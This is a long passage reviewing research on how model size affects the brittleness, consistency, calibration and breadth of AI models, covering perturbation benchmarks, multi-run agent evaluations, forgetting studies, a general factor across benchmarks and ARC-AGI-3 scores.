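The evidence that size reduces brittleness is weaker for recent models that answer questions about pictures than for the classifiers of 2021. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models by shifting, cropping or rotating images, or writing text over them, and counting how often the answer changed. The larger models were more accurate but at least as sensitive to these changes. In a model with 2 billion parameters, shifting the image changed 6 per cent of answers and rotating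 it changed 12 per cent. For 38 per cent of the images, at least one of the alterations changed the answer.

The different measures may explain much of the disagreement with the earlier studies. Shifting the images turned 694 right answers into wrong ones but also 618 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy barely changed. A count of changed answers includes both kinds and doesn't reflect a larger model's higher overall accuracy.

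### Misspelling and negation

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the wording of test questions and had people check the results. To study the effect of model size, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The score is the percentage of problems on which rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so lower is better.

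| Change | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Singaporean English | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Punctuation | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 changes | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Misspellings almost stopped mattering at 70 billion parameters, but negation remained a problem at every size. Each figure is based on only about 100 problems, so small differences mean little. For example, the 95 per cent interval for the smallest model's misspelling score runs from 5.5 to 17.4, and the larger models' intervals run from 0.6 to 7.0. The averages are more informative. They improved between 8 and 70 billion parameters, with no measurable further improvement at 405 billion.

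Unlike a misspelling, negation often changes the right answer. One problem describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls, in which a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a sports team, and asks how many pupils are not on the team. The answer is 17. In the altered version, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on the team, so the answer is 7. A model that still answers 17 has missed the negation. Otmakhova and colleagues see such errors as a sign that models have memorised the original problems.

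Reasoning models did better on negation. GPT-5 scored 7 and DeepSeek R1 scored 9, compared with 15 for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. But this advantage didn't carry over to every task. BERT, an older model with 110 million parameters, averaged 7.4 at picking out names of people, places and organisations, a task the researchers had trained it for. DeepSeek R1, which has about 6,000 times as many parameters, averaged 13.0.

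### Distractors and unfamiliar tools

People can usually ignore an irrelevant document on their desk. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do the same. It gave them questions from 11 datasets along with a random document, an unrelated conversation, or material that seems relevant but contains nothing that helps.

In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, robustness to all three kinds of distractor generally grew with size, but the only big improvement came between 4 and 8 billion. The results for 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts that larger models tolerate bigger changes of task, but they too found diminishing returns in very deep models.

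Models that did better on the original task were not always more robust either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest combined score without distractors, 77.8, but lookalike distractors cut it by 38 per cent. The open model gpt-oss-120b started at 72.0 and lost 30 per cent, so it finished with the higher score. The largest loss that Lee and colleagues report, 81 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters, is misleading because they combined the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. This model scored 0.8 per cent on one task. With an ordinary average, it lost about 45 per cent.

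With lookalikes present, more computation at the time of answering made models less accurate. Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times and sorted the answers by length, and the longer answers were less accurate on every dataset. But when they rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during training for picking out the useful information as well as for answering correctly, its combined score with lookalikes rose from 24.6 to 33.4. A 30-billion-parameter model without this training scored 41.6, so the reward closed about half of the gap without adding parameters.

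Agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, can face changes in their surroundings as well as in their instructions. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) sorts these changes into four types: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how its surroundings respond, and which outcomes earn a reward. The study compared agents built on Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Changes in observations did little harm at any size, and the harm from changed actions shrank slightly as models grew. But when the responses or rewards changed, larger agents generally lost as much as smaller ones, or more. The largest model held up best in only one family, and it still lost 40 per cent under changed rewards and 22 per cent under changed responses.

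### Altered mathematics problems

The best-known evidence that language models are brittle comes from GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and reported that the new versions lowered the scores of 25 models. In a separate test, adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. Many people took this as proof that the models were repeating familiar solutions instead of reasoning.

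The first of these findings has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The test has just 100 original problems, so chance has a considerable effect on scores. A model that gets 80 per cent of such problems right has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. In five of the eight models, the effect disappeared under all four of the other prompt formats tried. All eight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, but so did most of those tested, so this is little evidence about the effect of size. Długosz and colleagues didn't re-examine the irrelevant clauses.

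Newer models handle superficial changes to such problems well. In the FLUKE tests, GPT-5's average over the 13 changes was 1.6 per cent. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests, with changes of increasing severity, and gave them to four models. The stronger models coped with rewording, typing errors and odd formatting. But all four fell below 80 per cent of their original accuracy when the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as an order to disregard part of it. It is debatable whether obeying such an order is a mistake, since the order is part of what the user wrote. A clearer failure is that all four did badly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer when they should have pointed out the impossibility.

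Models differ more on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. Some of the transformations, such as ciphers and reversed text, aren't ordinary changes, though a patient person could undo them. Accuracy dropped by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47 per cent for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 53 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. But it also dropped by 52 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus, another leading model of the time, so the leading models were not consistently more robust. The developers of these three leading models don't publish their sizes, so these results can't show how much size affected the drops.

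### Why some changes yield to size and others don't

Increasing model size helps with misspellings, casual style and unusual tokens. These changes leave the original message recoverable, and a model that is better at predicting text is probably also better at working out what a garbled sentence was meant to say. Size does little when the model has to judge which part of the input matters, unless training rewards the right judgement. For example, the model may have to identify a bird without relying on the background, tell a useful document from one that only looks similar, or notice that the word "not" has changed a familiar problem.

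Larger models may also be less brittle because they retain more of the rare examples in their training data. This is more plausible than the explanation that they were trained on more variations, because in the comparison by Djolonga and colleagues, the larger network made fewer errors than the smaller one even though both were trained on the same pictures.

Unusual tokens partly test whether models need practice with a variation to cope with it, because language models train almost entirely on standard tokens. The losses were moderate and shrank as Qwen3 grew, whereas models that needed practice should have done very badly at every size. Ghosh and Jyothi also tried unusual tokens that kept the text at nearly its usual length. Scores on science questions fell from 88.0 to 87.9 in English and from 45.6 to 41.1 in Basque, which is much rarer in training data. Familiarity with the language seems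 to matter more than familiarity with the variation. The models may have had some indirect practice, however, since a misspelled word also breaks up into unusual tokens.

Training a model on unusual tokenizations did surprisingly little to make it less brittle. Ghosh and Jyothi gave Qwen3-8B extra training on about 1,100 English science questions, each split into tokens in up to 30 ways. Its score rose from 71.8 to 74.8 on unusual tokenizations and from 78.3 to 81.8 on the standard one, so its relative loss stayed at about 8.6 per cent. A version trained on 30 identical copies of each question lost 9.4 per cent, which suggests that the variety helped slightly. The training was brief, however, and other work they cite found that training on random tokenizations makes models more robust.

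Failures on negation are even harder to explain by a lack of exposure, because the word "not" is common throughout training text. Models may instead fail because they have seen the original problems too often. Researchers could test this by comparing models of different sizes on problems that none of them can have seen. *GSM-SEM* (2026) can generate such problems on demand by varying existing ones while keeping the final answer the same.

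## Consistency from one attempt to the next

A model can give different answers to the same input. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked it ten times, in identical words, whether the research supported each one. In several cases, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*.

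Language models' answers vary from one attempt to the next partly by design. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but results can still differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

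A system that solves a task on one attempt and fails the same task on the next is brittle, because the result shouldn't depend on something like how busy the server is.

Average accuracy doesn't measure consistency. Suppose two systems each get 80 per cent of their answers right. One always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 20, while the other has an 80 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt. If both try every task ten times, the first will solve 80 tasks all ten times, but the second will solve only about 11 tasks all ten times, because 0.8^10 is 0.107. Users can learn which tasks to avoid with the first system, but the second could fail at any task.

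ChatGPT was much closer to the first system. In mid-2025, using GPT-5 mini, it was right 80 per cent of the time on average and right all ten times on 72.9 per cent of the hypotheses. A year earlier, using GPT-3.5, it was right 76.5 per cent of the time and right all ten times on 66.3 per cent. But a system can give the same wrong answer every time. Even in 2025, ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4 per cent of the unsupported hypotheses, because it tended to agree with any statement it was given.

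The gap can be wider when a system has to take several steps. Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, tested a system that searches a company's product documentation by asking it 739 questions ten times each. It found the correct page at least once for 69.4 per cent of the questions and all ten times for 50.9 per cent. In a fifth of the pairs of runs that diverged, the first difference was the number of searches launched at the start.

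### Measuring consistency

If a system solves a task with probability *p*, and each attempt counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

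They calculate this score for each task and then average the scores.

| Chance of success, *p* | Consistency, (2*p* − 1)² | Chance that two attempts agree | Chance that five attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 82% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 82% | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

A model can get better at a task and score lower on this measure. A model that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and even one that succeeds nine times out of ten scores below 1. So if small models score as consistent as large ones, it may only be because they fail every time.

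The objection is right about a single task, but a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its overall consistency score. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.04 if it has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task, and 1 if it always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar contrast to answer the claim that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy must be consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

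Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave six Qwen3 models questions reworded without changing their meaning, and removed the randomness in how the models chose tokens. This tests rewording rather than repetition, but the same arithmetic applies. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of questions with conflicting results fell from 47.55 per cent for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 16.49 per cent for the one with 32 billion. Accuracy on the original wording rose from 62.7 to 94.2 per cent. All six models were right more than half the time, so we would expect consistency to rise with ability.

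On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the smallest model was more consistent than the next one up, but it got nothing right. Its results conflicted on only 8 per cent of questions. The next model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got about 1 per cent right, and its results conflicted on 47 per cent. Since right answers were so rare, most of those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

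A better measure for our purposes might be the share of a system's successes that it repeats when it tries again, which is the counterpart of relative robustness. For a single task this share is *p*, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the system improves, and a system that never succeeds gets no credit.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

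Every agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the developer allowed it. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data the tools returned. An overall reliability score combined consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicted its success.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. No model was very consistent in whether it succeeded from one attempt to the next. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

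Robustness and calibration generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These size comparisons are approximate because we can tell that GPT-4o mini is smaller than related models, but not by how much.

The objection to the measure may explain part of this result. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks than on its easier ones, which Rabanser and colleagues think is probably because they kept failing them. The researchers attribute the effect of size to larger models having more ways to solve a task and so varying more between attempts. Their consistency score also covers the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses, so an agent that reaches the right answer by a different route each time scores lower. Such an agent is harder to audit but not necessarily more brittle.

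*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also compared the steps agents took when they repeated a task. The small GPT-4.1-mini was the most consistent model tested, scoring 0.92 for the similarity of its tool-call sequences. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 0.71. The models come from different developers and differ in training as well as size, so the comparison shows only that a small model can be very consistent.

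Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, and the team used each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Other researchers might reasonably choose different measures or combine them differently. Agents sometimes need a higher temperature to do their best work, so testing them at a temperature of zero may make them look more reliable than they would be in use. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of consistency. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average with five attempts, although its true consistency score is 0.

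Variation between runs can also hide the effect of size. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared a larger and a smaller open-weight model on a coding task, using three agent programs. The larger model did better on average, but the smaller one would win 28 per cent of comparisons based on one run each. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 21 runs of each model. The larger model returned a result in slightly fewer runs, 144 out of 156 compared with 150 for the smaller one.

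### Calibration

In 1983, John McCarthy defined a brittle program partly by its failure to recognise its own limitations. An unreliable system is much less dangerous if it can warn its users when it is likely to fail. One way to test for this ability is to measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete about 80 per cent of the tasks on which it reports 80 per cent confidence.

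Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Recent models were better calibrated than older ones, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. But on τ-bench every agent was still overconfident, and the newer Claude models were only modestly better.

A model that reports 70 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which tasks to check. They also need discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks that the model gets right than on those it gets wrong. Recent models are better calibrated than earlier ones. Their discrimination has also generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

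### Systematic and random errors

Suppose the answer to a question is 10. One model answers 12 every time, and another alternates between 8 and 12. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first model's error is systematic and the second's is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

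Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers vary around that average. The first model has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, and the second has no bias and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues call a model's errors more incoherent when variance makes up a larger share of its total error.

The researchers gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and collected 30 answers to each. They sorted the questions by difficulty, measured by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more coherent. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less coherent because bias fell faster than variance as models grew, although this trend was noisy.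 Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't.

A larger model may look less coherent on hard questions partly because it has started to get some of them right. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance makes up a share *p* of the error. That share rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the model goes from passing one time in ten to nine times in ten. Over many pass-or-fail tasks, the share equals the chance that a second attempt at a task will succeed when the first has failed. Hägele and colleagues used a different formula for the MMLU questions, but report that other versions gave similar results.

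Hägele and colleagues found a clearer effect when they trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own, and since every step started where the last one ended, small errors could build up. Increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance. They conclude that larger networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow a long course reliably. However, these networks were tiny by current standards, and the task was artificial.

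The length of a model's reasoning predicted incoherence better than the model's size did. Even among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were much less coherent, though about equally accurate. This might be why agents are still inconsistent after years of growth in model size, since developers now give them longer tasks. The study didn't test what causes the effect.

Averaging several attempts reduces inconsistency more directly. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging left bias unchanged but reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging four answers cut variance to a quarter.

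Majority voting has a similar limit. On a question with two options, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will be right about 99 per cent of the time if it answers five times and goes with the majority. If it is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers that to 32 per cent. An agent also can't vote on an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

This result is some evidence against premise 2, that low functional complexity causes brittleness. Averaging reduces one form of brittleness without changing the network, and it adds only a trivial calculation. But it can't correct errors that the model makes every time, so correcting those might still require greater complexity.

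### Mistakes on easy questions

Users can work around a model's failures if they know where to expect them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether larger models fail mainly on questions that people find hard. They studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text, with 15 phrasings of each kind of question. They classed every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (giving no answer).

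Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were right more often, and their results depended less on how a question was phrased. But they still failed on easy questions. GPT-4 outperformed its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60 per cent of answers right even at the easiest level. A model that could add numbers with dozens of digits might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when the same sum was written as "3913 + 92 =".

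The newer models also gave wrong answers where earlier ones had given none, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Training to follow instructions was one cause. The LLaMA and BLOOM families included pairs of models that differed only in this training, and the trained versions avoided fewer questions and made more mistakes. Scaling also contributed, since right and wrong answers both became more common as training compute increased among models without this training, although this doesn't isolate the effect of size.

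"Less reliable" is a somewhat harsh description of these results. The earlier models often avoided a question by producing text that made no sense as an answer, rather than by stating that they could not answer. Still, nonsense is easy to spot, while people who checked the newer models' plausible mistakes often accepted them as correct. Zhou and colleagues note that they left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

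Later models have continued to make such mistakes. In a document accompanying the paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples from newer models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. The examples don't show how common the mistakes were.

A more recent test, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4 per cent, so it got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once. That is much better than we would expect from the models of 2024, though the two tests use different questions. The standard is also strict, since a model with a 99 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get only about 90 per cent of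 them right ten times in a row.

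## Narrowness and the range of tasks one system can do

For decades the best AI systems each did one thing. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is a standard example of narrow AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) remarks that not even the cleverest chess program could find its way to city hall. The *Breakout* programs of the 2010s learned their game instead of being programmed to play it, but these programs were narrow too, because engineers usually trained a separate network for each game.

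A single model can now write software, prove theorems and control a robot. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, up from 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2, a general model, also did better than most systems built specifically to control robots.

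Size is only one of the things that changed. More parameters would not have taught Deep Blue to do anything but play chess, because it was designed entirely for chess. Fable 5.2 is also cheaper and faster to use than Fable 5.1, so Anthropic probably didn't get the improvement just by making the model much bigger. To find out what size contributes, researchers have to vary it while keeping the training data the same.

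### Transfer and learning from examples

Transfer means that learning one task helps with another, as knowing Spanish helps with Italian. In 2021 Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured how transfer depends on size. They pretrained models of different sizes on the same English text, then trained them on a limited amount of Python code. For each model, they worked out how much extra code a model of the same size would have needed to do as well without the English text. When code was scarce, this amount followed the formula

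$$D_T \propto D_F^{0.18}\,N^{0.38}$$

where *D_T* is the extra code the pretraining was worth, *D_F* is the code the model actually trained on and *N* is the number of parameters. With the same text and the same code, a model ten times larger therefore got about 2.4 times as much benefit from its pretraining. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) also cites this work as showing that transfer improves consistently with size.

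Language models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will probably continue with the French for the fourth. This makes a model less narrow because nobody has to train it separately for each task.

The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 compared eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Scores rose with model size even without examples in the prompt, but they rose faster when the prompt included examples. Given examples of two-digit addition, the largest model got every sum right, while the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got about half right.

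This is good evidence that size widens the range of tasks a model can do. It is less clear that the models learned anything new from the prompt. Training text contains many sums and translations, so the models may have used the examples only to identify which familiar task to do.

### Forgetting

Another reason game-playing networks stayed narrow is catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on a second task changes parameters that the first task depends on, so the network gets worse at the first.

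In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) tested whether larger networks forget less. They pretrained image classifiers of several sizes on the same 14 million pictures. Each classifier then learned to sort pictures into five categories, such as cat and aeroplane, and afterwards into five others, such as dog and ship. After learning the second set, a network with 5.7 million parameters was about 6.5 percentage points less accurate on the first, while one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than half a point.

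The researchers stopped training some of the pretrained networks early, so that they were no more accurate on the first task than networks without pretraining. The pretrained networks still forgot less, which suggests that their advantage did not come only from learning the first task better. Among networks without pretraining, size made no clear difference to how much they forgot.

The researchers also found that larger pretrained networks represented different categories in directions more nearly perpendicular to each other. This fits the idea that larger networks have more room to keep features apart, so changing one feature damages the others less.

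Other studies disagree about how much size helps. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that size helped robot-control models even without pretraining. A measure of forgetting fell from 0.063 to 0.026 when the part that processes images grew from 80 to 400 million parameters. But *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study in which larger language models forgot more, and *RL's Razor* (2025) found that size did not change the trade-off between old and new abilities. Its models, whatever their size, got substantially worse at earlier tasks when they were trained on example answers until they were good at a set of science questions.

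Some of the apparent benefit of size may come from giving every model the same amount of new text. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), forgetting in the Pythia language models fell from 3.1 units of loss at 160 million parameters to 0.1 at 12 billion. But the 12-billion-parameter model had 75 times as many parameters, so it saw a 75th as much new text per parameter. Large models forgot more when they were given more new text, so size apparently lets a model absorb more before it forgets but doesn't prevent forgetting.

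### A common factor behind benchmark scores

If increasing size makes models broader, their scores on different tasks should rise together. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this pattern with a single number, the general factor or *g*. Krakauer (2026) calculated an equivalent of *g* for language models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

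The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales every column to have the same average and spread, then works out how strongly each pair of columns correlates. The common factor is the weighted combination of columns that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If there are *K* benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the factor's share of the total variation is

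$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

A single factor explains only 20 per cent of the variance in scores across five benchmarks if they are unrelated, and 90 per cent if their correlations are 0.875. Krakauer found 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Larger samples of models give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent for 156 models, and Ilić and Gignac found 66 per cent for 591. The figure for people is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

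Size seems to be part of the explanation. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac report that models with more parameters scored higher on the common factor, though with diminishing returns. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three related abilities instead of one. Comprehension, the most important of the three, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so size could account for about half of the variation in it. But larger models often have more training data too, and these correlations don't separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

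A common factor doesn't show that any of the models is general. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 per cent on chess puzzles and 1, 2 and 3 per cent on legal questions. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation, yet even the best model gets 97 per cent of the legal questions wrong. Rescaling the columns removes the average scores, so the result can't depend on how well the models do on average. It also covers only the tasks in the table.

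The factor might not reflect a shared ability either. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across models released over several years. When Krakauer adjusted for release date, the factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The remaining 77 per cent could come from size, overlapping training data or developers working to improve the same well-known scores.

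The factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to be sure. If the change is real, reasoning training improved some abilities much more than others.

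### Does growth bring new abilities?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims about scaling. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error falls as a power of training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls.

Supporters connect prediction and ability with an argument about compression. A model can't memorise every sentence it might have to predict, so to predict text very well it has to find the patterns that produced the text. For example, working out who committed the crime would help it predict the last line of a detective story. Better prediction should therefore require more understanding, which should bring new abilities.

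The weak hypothesis is easy to test by checking whether the error follows the curve. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the strong hypothesis can't be refuted, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model has no new abilities, a supporter can always say that the next one will. The usual definition of an emergent ability also includes unpredictability, so an ability that somebody predicted correctly wouldn't count as emergent.

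This is a fair objection to the general claim, but supporters can easily make testable versions of the claim by naming a task, a model size and a minimum score before anyone trains the model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to do this.

Researchers also dispute whether abilities appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, gets each digit right with probability *p*, and scores only if all five are right. Its chance of scoring is *p*^5. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far the GPT models' answers to arithmetic problems were from the right ones, the jumps disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image models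 by choosing a suitable measure.

The all-or-nothing score still matters to anyone using the model, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But if the underlying abilities grow gradually, researchers should be able to predict them by using finer measures on smaller models. That would make the strong hypothesis easier to test and less mysterious. It would also mean that a small model may already have the beginnings of many abilities it seems to lack.

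### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, test whether a system can handle tasks it hasn't seen before. The first two versions consist of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In the third, which came out in March 2026, the solver plays simple games on a 64-by-64 grid without being told the rules, the controls or the goal.

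The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report, says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. To score a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly efficient person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more.

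At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent. The scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Released or tested | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |

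In July the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, models would come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for dated predictions like this, although this one concerned time rather than size. It came true in September on one setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

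The games are new to the models and have little to do with language, so this is real evidence of greater breadth. But a model can become good at unfamiliar games of this type without becoming equally good at other unfamiliar tasks. The foundation keeps its scoring games private, but developers can still train models on many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, though nobody had given it that numbering.

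Opus 5 was Anthropic's first model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on games of the same genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

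The rise is even weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the developers don't publish how many parameters these models have. Some large differences had other causes. With the same number of parameters, Astra's score on the standard setup went from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer, and to 98.6 per cent when the software also preserved its reasoning.

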